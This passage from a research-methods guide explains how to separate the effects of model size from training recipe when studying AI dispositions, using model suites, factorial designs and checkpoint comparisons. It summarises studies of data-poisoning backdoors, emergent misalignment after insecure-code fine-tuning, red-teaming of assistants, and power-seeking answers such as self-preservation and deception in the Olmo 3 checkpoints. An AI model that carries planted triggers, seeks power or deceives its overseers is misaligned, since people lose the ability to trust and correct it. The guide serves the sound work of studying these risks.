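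Llama's training recipe varies across releases. According to the model card for *Llama-3.2-1B*, Meta pruned the 1B and 3B models and trained them on the predictions of the 8B and 70B models from Llama 3.1. The card describes the post-training recipe only as "similar" to that of Llama 3.1. A series of Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B therefore includes both pruned small models and the larger models whose predictions they were trained on.

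### aiXamine's comparison of sizes

The safety comparison *aiXamine* separates size from post-training by comparing models within the Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. This depends on the assumption that the models in each family share their architecture and post-training and "differ only in size". It finds that overall scores rise steeply up to about 4 billion parameters and then level off. Qwen3.5, for example, rises from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but gains only about 3 more points by 27 billion.

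Models in the same suite don't always share a recipe. According to the Qwen3 report, the small models had different post-training from the largest. The Llama 3 report supports only the claim that the procedure was similar across sizes. Gemma 3 comes closest to a shared recipe, since its report describes one post-training approach, but its models differ in training length and in whether they can process images. Qwen3.5 is a later generation, so the Qwen3 report can't establish how its models were trained.

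This weakens the case for a threshold at 4 billion parameters. Distillation could produce the same curve, because a student large enough to copy its teacher well would score almost as high as the teacher. In Llama 3, the recipe changes between the pruned 3B model and the 8B model, which is also where the supposed threshold falls. The threshold may still be real, but results from a model family with these differences can't establish it.

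*aiXamine* itself provides strong evidence that distillation matters. In another of its comparisons, which holds the base model fixed, distillation from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cut an 8B Llama model's score for resistance to misleading changes in its prompts from 56.9 to 2.6. Another distillation method did far less damage. Unlike the harmful method, Qwen3's also corrects the student model on responses that the student generates, so the result doesn't show that Qwen3's small models are fragile. The result still supports the study's broader claim that post-training has a large effect, a claim that doesn't depend on the comparison of sizes.

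### A finding that needed suites

Some questions can be answered only with models whose training is on record, such as whether different models go through the same phases as they learn to predict words. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) asked this in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*.

Michaelov and colleagues analysed 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint of each model separately. These included Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, some with extra seeds, and GPT-2 models trained on a different dataset. They also trained 18 small models of their own, with six seeds for each of three architectures: a transformer (the usual design for language models) and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. For each seed, all three architectures trained on the same text at each step.

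The researchers then compared each model's predictions with simple statistics of its training text. One was the n-gram probability, which predicts a word w from the n − 1 words before it:

P(w | previous n − 1 words) = count(those words followed by w) / count(those words)

With n = 1, this is how common the word is. When a sequence never appeared in the training text, the researchers used shorter ones instead. The other main statistic was how close a word's meaning is to the meaning of the words before it.

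The models learned in much the same order. Their predictions first came to resemble the frequencies of single words, then those of two-word sequences, then those of longer sequences, up to the five words tested. As each resemblance grew, the earlier ones faded. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities models gave to words. Among the 18 small models, predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards, even between models with different architectures.

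Larger models moved further away from the statistics of short sequences than smaller ones did, but they passed through the same phases. Michaelov and colleagues could see this only because they could count sequences in the training text, follow the models across checkpoints, and compare several sizes trained with the same recipe.

All the models above 345 million parameters were Pythia transformers, while the Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million, so it is still unclear whether architecture matters more in large models. The study also covers only word prediction in pretraining, and two models with the same early phases could still become very different assistants.

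Zhu and colleagues' results with Chinese-Pythia show that even a controlled suite can yield conflicting evidence about the effects of size. They tested how well each word's surprisal under a model predicts how long people spend reading it. All five model sizes were trained on the same 30 billion tokens.

Larger models predicted total reading time better for a detective novel, where the gain in statistical fit rose from 1,216 for the smallest model to 2,642 for the largest. For encyclopedia-style passages, the gain fell from 100 to 28. The datasets differ in size, so only the direction of each trend is comparable. A test on either text alone would have supported a general claim about scale that the other contradicts. The same could easily happen with sycophancy if one test used questions about arithmetic and another used questions about politics.

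### What the suites can't show

The main problem with the research suites is that their models show few of the dispositions people worry about. Pythia dates from 2023 and stops at 12 billion parameters. DataDecide and Chinese-Pythia stop near 1 billion. OlmPool's models are larger, but they had relatively little training, and Bertsch and colleagues themselves call them weak.

None of these suites includes assistants. A researcher can still give a base model the start of a conversation and check whether its continuation flatters the user. But this mostly measures how the model predicts such a conversation would go, which may be a poor guide to how an assistant trained from it would behave. Refusing a harmful request or hiding a mistake from a supervisor is even harder to study this way.

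The smallest models in a suite may not be able to do the task at all, so a suite with many sizes may have only a few usable ones. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which used Pythia to study the order in which skills appear, left out every model below 410 million parameters because of poor performance. The same cut-off would remove much of DataDecide's range.

OLMo and Apertus avoid some of these problems, but each has only two to four sizes. No public suite currently has many sizes, capable models and identical post-training at every size.

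### How to choose

A researcher choosing among these models can work through the following checks:

1. Does the disposition appear in base models? If it doesn't, the research suites are useful only to someone prepared to add post-training. OLMo 2 and the direct-answer versions of Olmo 3 are the best places to start.
2. Which sizes can do the task? A short capability test will show which models to drop. At least three sizes should remain, because two can't show whether a change is steady or sudden.
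3. Did each size learn in the same way? "Distillation", "pruning" and "lightweight models" are warning signs in a technical report. If the recipes split late, comparing checkpoints from before the split may rescue the comparison.
4. Does the question concern particular training text? If so, the suite needs a record of what each model read and when. Pythia's is the most convenient.
5. Is the recipe available at more than one size? *Puro-2B* (2026) lists SmolLM3-3B and Instella-3B among the models with published recipes, but a single size can't show what size does.

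If no suitable suite is available, an open-weight family can still suggest where to look for effects of scale. The researcher should list the known differences between its sizes next to the results, and check whether the trend also appears in the best-matched pair, such as the 4B and 12B models of Gemma 3.

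## Crossing model size with a change in training

A suite provides one recipe at several sizes. To find out whether a change in training has the same effect at every size, a researcher has to make that change at each size. An experiment that includes every combination of size and recipe has a factorial design.

### What the regression measures

Researchers can analyse such an experiment by fitting

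Y = a + b·log(size) + c·recipe + d·log(size)·recipe + error

Y is the measured behaviour and size is the number of parameters. Recipe is 0 for the old recipe and 1 for the new one. With logarithms to base 10, the coefficients mean the following:

- b is the change in behaviour for each tenfold increase in size under the old recipe.
- c is the effect of switching to the new recipe at the size where log(size) is zero.
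- d is the interaction, the amount by which the recipe's effect changes with each tenfold increase in size. The slope under the new recipe is b + d.

c is easy to misread because log(size) is zero for a model with one parameter, so c is the effect of the training change on a model of that size. Researchers should divide every parameter count by that of a model they care about, so that c is the effect on that model instead. If the two sizes in the invented example differ by a factor of ten, c is 10 points with the small model as the reference and 30 with the large one, while d is 20 in both cases.

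Estimating the four coefficients requires at least four cells, with two sizes under each of two recipes. With only one run in each of the four cells, the equation fits perfectly and the error can't be estimated, so the researcher also needs repeated runs or more sizes. Each further recipe adds its own c and d, so k recipes require at least 2k cells.

The interaction is also harder to measure than the average effects. Suppose results vary between runs with standard deviation σ, and each of the four cells has n independent runs. The average effect of the recipe across the two sizes has a standard error of σ/√n, while the interaction (large-B minus large-A minus small-B plus small-A) has a standard error of 2σ/√n. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect therefore takes four times as many runs.

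Medical researchers often accept this imbalance. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes a trial that gave each of 1,571 smokers one of eight combinations of text messages. The trial's designers chose the sample size to detect the average effects and treated interactions as secondary. Someone who wants to know whether a training method will still work in a larger model can't treat the interaction as secondary, because it is the main question.

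Sometimes size hardly matters. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports on safety classifiers with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained with different kinds of label. With simple safe-or-unsafe labels, scores ranged from 67.8 to 68.3 across the three sizes. With five grades of safety, they ranged from 77.9 to 78.7. So c is about 10 points, while b and d are close to zero. These scores measure a capability, and results for dispositions have been less clear-cut.

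### Anthropic's twelve-cell experiment

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, ran an early experiment of this kind at Anthropic. They crossed three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) with four types of assistant:

- The plain model saw one example conversation before each chat.
- The prompted model saw 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.
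- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 responses, and a preference model (a reward model trained on human judgements) picked the two least harmful.
- The RLHF model had further training to score well with the preference model.

The team recruited 324 crowdworkers to provoke the assistants into harmful output, assigned them to models at random and collected 38,961 attempts. The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The preference model also scored each message from the assistant, and the team used the worst score in each conversation.

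The RLHF models became harder to provoke into harmful responses as they grew, as measured by a preference model whose higher scores mean less harm. The other three types showed a flat trend. If the plain model is treated as the old recipe and RLHF as the new one, b is about zero and d is clearly positive.

This is an interaction between scale and RLHF. Size made little difference to three of the four model types, so larger models were not safer in general. RLHF made models safer, but by an amount that depended on their size. A developer who had tried RLHF only on the smallest model would have underestimated its effect at 52 billion parameters.

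The rejection-sampling models' scores also stayed flat as size increased, but at a safer level. These models were the hardest to provoke at every size, and the RLHF models matched their score only at 52 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues report that the rejection-sampling models tended to resist provocation by being evasive.

The interaction appeared only in the preference model's scores. The workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any type of assistant. These ratings are noisy, because when other people reviewed a sample of the conversations, agreement on success was low (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the preference model's scores are biased, because RLHF had trained the assistants to raise them. Larger models may simply have learned to raise them more effectively.

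The Preference model's size also changed with the assistant's. The 2.7-billion-parameter RLHF model was trained against a preference model of the same size, as was the 52-billion-parameter one. Ganguli and colleagues point out that other pairings were possible. The rejection-sampling models used the same pairings and showed no trend, which is mild evidence that a larger preference model wasn't enough by itself to produce one.

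Another concern was that about 80% of the attacks came from about 50 workers. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that controlled for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of each attack's aim and the recruitment platform, and included model size, model type and their interactions as predictors. The main results held. The regression treated size as three separate categories, so it didn't assume that the effect of size was linear. It couldn't estimate how much the results would vary if Anthropic trained the same models again, because there was only one model for each combination of size and type.

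A much broader but looser comparison found a similar pattern. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) gave a questionnaire to 206 open-weight models. One of the questionnaire's scales measures how readily a model claims states such as distress or an ambition for power. The score had almost no relation to size among base models (a correlation of 0.11), but larger post-trained models scored lower (a correlation of −0.42), by about 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale for each tenfold increase in parameters.

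Here too, size seems to matter only after post-training. But these models came from 11 organisations with different recipes, and the organisations that build the largest models may also train hardest against such claims. The effect of post-training on this score varied widely between organisations, from a rise of 0.41 to a fall of 0.39. Plisiecki and colleagues call the link with size exploratory.

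### Reinforcement learning with opposite effects at two sizes

Training from scratch removes the uncertainty about starting models. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, did this with models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained both on mathematical documents and added sets of worked problems in recognisable formats:

- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems with solutions written as Python functions.
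- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems with solutions in code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems with solutions in ordinary prose.

The researchers could therefore tell which dataset an answer resembled. They then applied reinforcement learning to school-level word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In almost every case, the model ended up using only one format, and which format it was depended on the model's size.

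| Worked problems in pretraining | Format of the 150M model after reinforcement learning | Format of the 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| All three sets | TinyGSM code | Prose |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code | Prose |
| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code | OpenMathInstruct1 code |

The mix of formats each model started with doesn't explain which format it ended up using. With all three sets, prose was the 1B model's least common format before reinforcement learning, and its TinyGSM-style answers were more accurate than its prose ones. In the last row, the 150M model began with 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but it moved to TinyGSM's format within one pass through the problems.

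Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers in TinyGSM's format in the small model and lowered it in the large one, so the effect of the recipe changed sign with size. The average effect over the two sizes could be close to zero even though both models had changed completely.

Changing the data mixture also moved the small model away from TinyGSM, as increasing its size had. When Zhao and colleagues doubled OpenMathInstruct1 from four copies to eight, the 150M model settled on OpenMathInstruct1's format instead, and its accuracy dropped. The five mixtures reported for the 1B model on a harder mathematics test don't include this one, so a useful comparison is missing.

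Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model is better at reaching correct answers in prose, while the smaller one relies on simpler code. If so, capability explains much of the difference in style. The 1B model also received less text per parameter, and both sizes used the same pretraining learning rate, so the measured effect of size includes the effects of holding tokens and settings fixed. The training algorithm also affected the style. With GRPO instead, the 150M model first leaned towards prose and then switched to TinyGSM. Even so, the 1B model moved away from TinyGSM with all three mixtures in the table, which makes a chance result less likely.

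### Separating the number of documents from their share

Some recipe changes have a dose, and the experimenter has to decide how to measure it. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker plants documents in the training text to give a model a hidden unwanted behaviour. As training sets grow, a fixed number of planted documents becomes a smaller share of the text, so larger models might seem safer.

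*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, though they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required a fixed share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

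The logic is easiest to see in a regression:

success = a + p·log(number of documents) + q·log(clean tokens) + error

For small doses, the documents' share of the training text is roughly proportional to the number of documents divided by the number of clean tokens. If only the share matters, q equals −p, because doubling both the documents and the clean text leaves the share roughly unchanged. If only the number of documents matters, q is zero. The researchers could tell these cases apart because they tried three different numbers of documents.

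But the main runs can't separate the effect of clean data from that of model size, because the number of tokens is always 20 times the number of parameters. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, and this could offset the dilution of those examples by the extra clean text, keeping the required number constant.

Souly and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also training the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of text. The results were similar, so a fourfold change in clean data made little difference at these sizes. These runs also allow the two sizes to be compared on nearly equal data, since the smaller model on double data saw about 24 billion tokens and the larger one on half data saw about 20 billion. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, size and data still rise together. The experiment required 72 models, covering eight combinations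 of size and data, three numbers of poisoned documents, and three seeds.

The result may not carry over to other kinds of harm. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) varied the dose of corrupted text, measured as a share ε, and recorded the general loss of quality in predicting clean text. They fitted the damage as C·ε^a, and both C and a rose with model size, so the effect of the dose interacted with size.

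### The same fine-tuning on unmatched models

Few researchers can pretrain large models, so many apply one controlled change to existing models. One example is the study of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, from four families. They trained one version of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, using two random seeds for most pairs. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and an AI judge scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. They subtracted the insecure version's score from the secure version's, which removes any drop in alignment caused by fine-tuning on code in general.

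This difference is the effect of the recipe at one size, which is c + d·log(size) in the regression. If it trends up or down with size, size and recipe interact. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the difference, and only two open models showed a significant effect with both seeds.

| Model | Parameters | Difference, first seed | Difference, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
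| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |

The fine-tuning data is the same throughout, but the starting models are not matched. The two Llama models have the same size and differ by about 1.5 points on average, which is more than the effect in Qwen3-235B. Earlier training therefore matters, and a correlation across 13 models can't show how much of the apparent size trend comes from it. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that family effects or the two largest models could account for the result.

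The Qwen models' results do rise with model size, but the training recipe may differ even within this series, because the smaller models in the original Qwen3 release were distilled from larger ones.

Fine-tuning may also have been stronger at some model sizes than at others, because the researchers used scaling rules to choose each model's learning rate. When they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, its misalignment fell by 76.5%, while it still learned nearly all of the task. Differences in learning rate could therefore explain part of the size trend. Testing several rates at each size would show whether they do.

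In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models, from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. They found no clear relation between a model's size and how misaligned it became. Their main score is the average increase in eight kinds of bad behaviour, as a fraction of the possible increase. A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model had the highest score, 0.565. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306, Qwen3-8B 0.236 and Qwen3-32B 0.197.

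The 4B and 12B Gemma 3 models probably give the fairest comparison of sizes, because their recipes are fairly well matched. They scored 0.217 and 0.220, although the 12B model became more sycophantic (a shift of 0.116, against 0.005 for the 4B). Each fine-tuning used only one seed, so the closeness of the scores could partly be luck.

Llama-3.3-70B showed no consistent effect in Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code test but had the second-highest score across the 13 datasets here. A model's susceptibility therefore seems to depend on the fine-tuning data and how harm is measured, so size alone does not determine it.

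Applying the same training procedure to every model doesn't guarantee that it reaches the same share of each network. Domingues and colleagues trained small sets of added parameters rather than the whole network. In Qwen3.8-27B, which scored only 0.001, these additions reached the attention mechanism in 16 of 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different mechanism. This may explain why fine-tuning hardly affected the model's behaviour.

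The first study found consistent effects only above 200 billion parameters, and the second tested models only up to 70 billion, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A threshold above 200 billion is possible, but the evidence for it comes from very few models. The OLMo and Apertus models can't be used to test it, because the largest have 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, respectively.

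### When the full grid costs too much

The first models to train are the smallest and largest that can do the task, each under both recipes. Middle sizes can be trained later because they mainly show the shape of the trend.

The compute needed to compare two training recipes at two model sizes depends on whether the recipes differ in pretraining. If they differ only in post-training, the researcher can post-train one base model of each size in both ways, so the four models take two pretraining runs. If the recipes differ in pretraining, each of the four models needs its own run. With the same number of tokens per parameter, a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times the compute, so the two large models account for about 99% of the total. Repeating the small runs adds little compute and gives a first estimate of chance variation, though large models may vary by a different amount.

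| Cells | What they measure | What they can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Small-A, large-B | The total change | Size, recipe and interaction |
| Small-A, small-B, large-A | Size under recipe A; the recipe in the small model | Nothing shows whether the recipe works differently in the large model |
| Small-A, large-A, large-B | Size under recipe A; the recipe in the large model | The recipe's general effect and the part that needs a large model |
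| All four, one run each | Size, recipe and interaction | Interaction and chance |
| All four, with repeats | The same, with an estimate of error | A straight trend and a curved one |

Which three cells to train depends on the decision. A developer who already has large-A and is thinking of switching recipes should train large-B, because that measures the recipe's effect on the model people will use. Training small-B instead takes much less compute, but the developer must then assume that the interaction is zero and predict large-B as large-A + small-B − small-A. In the invented example, this prediction is 30%, while the true value is 50%.

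A recipe often contains several changes, and the number of combinations doubles with each one. A fractional factorial design covers only a balanced selection of them. Take size, data and reward, with two versions of each. All combinations need eight runs, and a researcher might try these four:

| Size | Data | Reward | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | New | New | 20% |
| Large | Old | Old | 0% |
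| Small | New | Old | 0% |
| Small | Old | New | 0% |

Suppose the new reward adds 20 points in the large model and nothing else has any effect. The two runs with new data average 10%, and the two with old data average 0%, so the new data appears to add 10 points. In these four runs, the effect of the data and the interaction between size and reward produce the same pattern, which statisticians call aliasing. A selection this small therefore cannot show whether the effect of a recipe change depends on size.

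Larger selections separate effects better. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to a language model that uses about 51 million parameters per token, training 16 of the 32 possible combinations with two seeds each. This selection separates the interaction between any two changes from the effects of individual changes and from the interactions of other pairs, as long as interactions among three or more changes are negligible.

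The results show why combinations are worth testing. One of the changes, a gate on the attention mechanism's output, reduced the loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it alone to the basic model, but its average effect over the 16 combinations was almost zero.

The measured interaction between the gate and a new optimiser was 0.0108 with one seed and 0.0124 with the other, so it is probably not noise. But in this selection of combinations, it is aliased with the joint interaction of the other three changes. Sengupta could not separate the two by adding seeds and would have to train some of the 16 missing combinations.

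A researcher could make model size one of the five factors in such a design. Half of the 16 runs would then use the large model, and each interaction between size and one recipe change would be aliased with the three-way interaction of the other changes. If one of these interactions looks important, the researcher should next run the missing combinations of size and that change, with the rest of the recipe held fixed.

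## Following one model's checkpoints through preference and reasoning training

To study only post-training, a researcher can often skip the full grid of sizes and recipes and start with a single model whose developer saved checkpoints during training. Suppose the researcher tests the model after SFT and again after DPO. Both checkpoints have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining, because the DPO checkpoint was trained from the SFT one. If the DPO checkpoint gives more harmful answers, and the difference is too large to be chance variation in the testing, something in the DPO stage caused it.

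This design fixes the size s and most of the recipe r in Y(s, r, u), but capability can still change between checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 7B Olmo 3 reasoning model's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 57.6% after SFT to 64.6% at the end of reinforcement learning. Training can also weaken abilities that it doesn't reward. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that another 7B Olmo 3 model's accuracy on a recall test fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. Testing capability at each checkpoint helps to distinguish changes in disposition from changes in capability.

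### How to compare checkpoints

1. Choose the checkpoints before seeing any results. Include the end of every stage and several points inside the stage of interest.
2. Give every checkpoint the same test items, system prompt, sampling settings and response limit. The limit should leave room for the longest answers.
3. Use one judge throughout, and compare its verdicts with people's labels at an early checkpoint and a late one.
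4. Compare the checkpoints item by item.
5. Look at the whole path, because a behaviour can rise and fall between two similar ends.

A judge whose mistakes depend on the model's style can distort a comparison between checkpoints, even if the same judge is used throughout. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced how Olmo 3 models came to write "wait" before reconsidering a step. People labeled 60 sentences from the start and end of one reinforcement learning run. By their labels, the share of sentences that revised an earlier step rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one AI judge's labels, the share in the same sentences fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because the judge labeled far too many sentences from the start as revisions. A second AI judge's labels were close to the human ones.

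To compare the checkpoints item by item, let b be the number of items on which only the earlier checkpoint shows the behaviour, and c the number on which only the later one does. The net change is c − b. If training had no effect, each of these items would be equally likely to change in either direction, so c would follow a binomial distribution with b + c trials and a probability of one half. Items with the same result at both checkpoints drop out, which removes much of the noise from differences in item difficulty.

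### The checkpoints that Olmo 3 releases

Olmo 3 is the natural place to try this. Its checkpoints cover both the ends of stages and many points inside them.

| Lineage | Starts from | Ends of stages | Points inside a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | Base model | SFT, DPO, RLVR | SFT steps 5,000 to 43,000; RLVR steps 25 to 1,375 |
| 32B Think | Base model | SFT, DPO, RLVR after 750 steps (Olmo 3) and 2,300 steps (Olmo 3.1) | RLVR steps 100 to 2,300 |
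| 7B and 32B Instruct | Think SFT checkpoint | SFT, DPO, RLVR | None tested |
| 7B RL-Zero | Base model | One model each for mathematics, code, instruction following, general tasks and a mix | Mathematics: steps 100 to 1,900 |

The last column gives the ranges that Kou and colleagues tested. Think is the reasoning version and Instruct is the direct-answer version, while RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The model card for AllenAI's *Olmo 3 7B Think* explains how to load a checkpoint from within a stage by its step number, such as "step_1375". AllenAI's *olmo 3 post training*, a collection of the released models and data, lists intermediate RL-Zero checkpoints for each domain.

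The labels on some of these checkpoints leave out part of their training history. Ettinger and colleagues made the Think SFT release by averaging the weights of two SFT runs with different learning rates, so it isn't a checkpoint from any single run. The Instruct models start from Think SFT rather than the base model, so "Instruct SFT" has been through two rounds of SFT. The final RL-Zero mathematics model has no documented step number. Kou and colleagues know only that it comes after step 1,900, so they leave it off the step axis.

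### Power-seeking answers at 16 checkpoints

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) uses the 7B Think checkpoints to test an old worry about AI, that agents with very different goals will find many of the same steps useful, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. This is called instrumental convergence. Reinforcement learning might strengthen these tendencies because it rewards a model for reaching goals.

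The researchers gave 76 tasks to each of 16 checkpoints: SFT, DPO, 13 points within RLVR and the final release. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The model then has to say what it would do, including any steps that people might not notice at once. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for signs of unrequested aims such as self-preservation or deception, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as power-seeking.

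| Checkpoint | Power-seeking answers | 95% interval | New since SFT (c) | Gone since SFT (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | | |
| DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 18 | 8 |
| RLVR step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% | 15 | 8 |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 22 | 6 |
| RLVR step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 17 | 7 |
| RLVR step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% | 13 | 8 |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 10 | 12 |
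| RLVR step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% | 6 | 12 |
| Final release | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 3 | 13 |

A researcher with only the SFT and final checkpoints would have seen a fall from 25.0% to 11.8% and missed everything in between.

The clearest change came during RLVR. RLVR started from the DPO checkpoint, so its effect is the drop from 38.2% to 11.8%, and the intervals for those two figures don't overlap. Alparslan and colleagues' significance tests instead compare the final release with SFT, which combines the effects of DPO and RLVR and makes the change look half as large.

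The rise is less certain. The binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the increase from SFT to DPO. The rate stayed above the SFT level at every checkpoint up to step 600, which makes a real increase more likely, but neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so they aren't independent evidence. The evidence for a peak at step 200 is weak. That checkpoint gave only six more power-seeking answers than the DPO checkpoint, and the rate was much lower at steps 175 and 275. The highest of many noisy measurements is usually high partly by luck. The data fit a simpler path just as well, in which the rate rises at DPO, changes little over the first 450 steps of RLVR and then falls.

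The evidence that the model ended up below its SFT level comes from the final release. The binomial test against SFT gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the final release, but about 0.24 for step 1,375. Alparslan and colleagues give no step number for the final release, so it is unclear how much further training separates the two. The fall from the DPO level, however, is already clear at step 1,375.

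Some answers may have changed between checkpoints for trivial reasons. The researchers took one response per task and always chose the most likely next token, so a tiny shift in probabilities can change one token and then the rest of the response. Sampling several responses per task would give more stable rates. Prompt wording is less of a concern because every checkpoint answered the same mixture of harshly worded and neutral tasks.

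The judging is a bigger worry. Alparslan and colleagues had a second AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same responses, but it seems to have flagged very little at any checkpoint, so its scores can't be used to confirm that power-seeking rose or fell. The two judges agreed on 69% of verdicts on average, 55% at step 200 and 88% for the final release. They suggest that the final answers are easier to classify consistently. But GPT-4o flagged 46% of the answers at step 200 and 12% of the final ones, so a judge that never flagged anything would agree with it on 54% and 88%. At all 16 checkpoints, the published agreement is within three answers of what such a judge would produce. The average gap between the two judges' scores is also close to GPT-4o's own average score, as it would be if Gemini gave mostly zeros. To check the trend, people would have to label a sample of answers from several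 checkpoints, which Alparslan and colleagues also recommend.

### Could the response limit explain the fall?

Alparslan and colleagues stopped every response at 1,024 tokens. During RLVR, the Olmo 3 reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per answer on average, and Ettinger and colleagues allowed 32,768 when they tested the finished models. A question about a conference may need less reasoning than the training problems, which were often difficult mathematics or code. The 1,024-token limit probably still cut off many responses before they reached a final answer, but Alparslan and colleagues don't report how many.

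This could bias the path as well as add noise. Ettinger and colleagues found that the 7B model's answers became slightly shorter early in RLVR and then slowly grew longer. If later checkpoints wrote more reasoning before reaching a plan, fewer plans would have fit into the first 1,024 tokens. The power-seeking score would then fall even if the model's final decisions stayed the same. The limit could most easily have produced the late fall, which is the best-supported part of the path.

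A rerun with a limit of 32,768 tokens would show whether this happened. It should include the share of unfinished responses at each checkpoint and a comparison of the checkpoints on items where both produced finished responses. When Kou and colleagues counted occurrences of "wait", they similarly repeated key comparisons on finished responses only.

The 32B results don't resolve the question. Alparslan and colleagues tested this model only after SFT and at the end of training, so they would have missed any temporary rise after DPO. Between those two checkpoints, the rate of power-seeking answers fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. Seventeen power-seeking answers disappeared and seven appeared, the same net change of ten as in the 7B model. The response limit could also have affected these results, and the two sizes had different post-training data, so the higher rates at 32B aren't good evidence of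 an effect of size.

### Safety at 12 checkpoints

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) covers more lineages with fewer checkpoints in each. The study tested the 7B base model, three Think checkpoints, three Instruct checkpoints and five RL-Zero models. Each model gave one response to each harmful request in SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave real help.

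| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct final | 3.9% | 9.8% |

On SORRY-Bench, DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning then lowered it. Between SFT and the final Think model, the rate fell slightly on one benchmark and rose slightly on the other, so a single benchmark would not have reliably shown the direction of change.

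The Think models gave more unsafe answers than the Instruct models at every matching stage. Latif and colleagues do not attribute this difference to reasoning training, because the two branches use different data and training objectives.

The recipes support their caution. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that Think SFT uses about 2.3 million examples with written reasoning from two teacher models, and that Instruct SFT starts from that checkpoint and adds about 2.2 million examples without the reasoning, from a wider range of sources. Ettinger and colleagues' data tables show that the added examples include about 110,000 on safety, on top of about 90,000 in Think SFT. Safety prompts also make up about 10% of the Instruct DPO data, against 6% for Think. The Instruct models may be safer because they had more safety training.

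The shared starting point allows one proper checkpoint comparison. From Think SFT to Instruct SFT, the unsafe rate fell from 8.9% to 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and from 13.8% to 4.8% on AILuminate. The second round of SFT caused these drops, but either the extra safety data or the switch to direct answers could be responsible.

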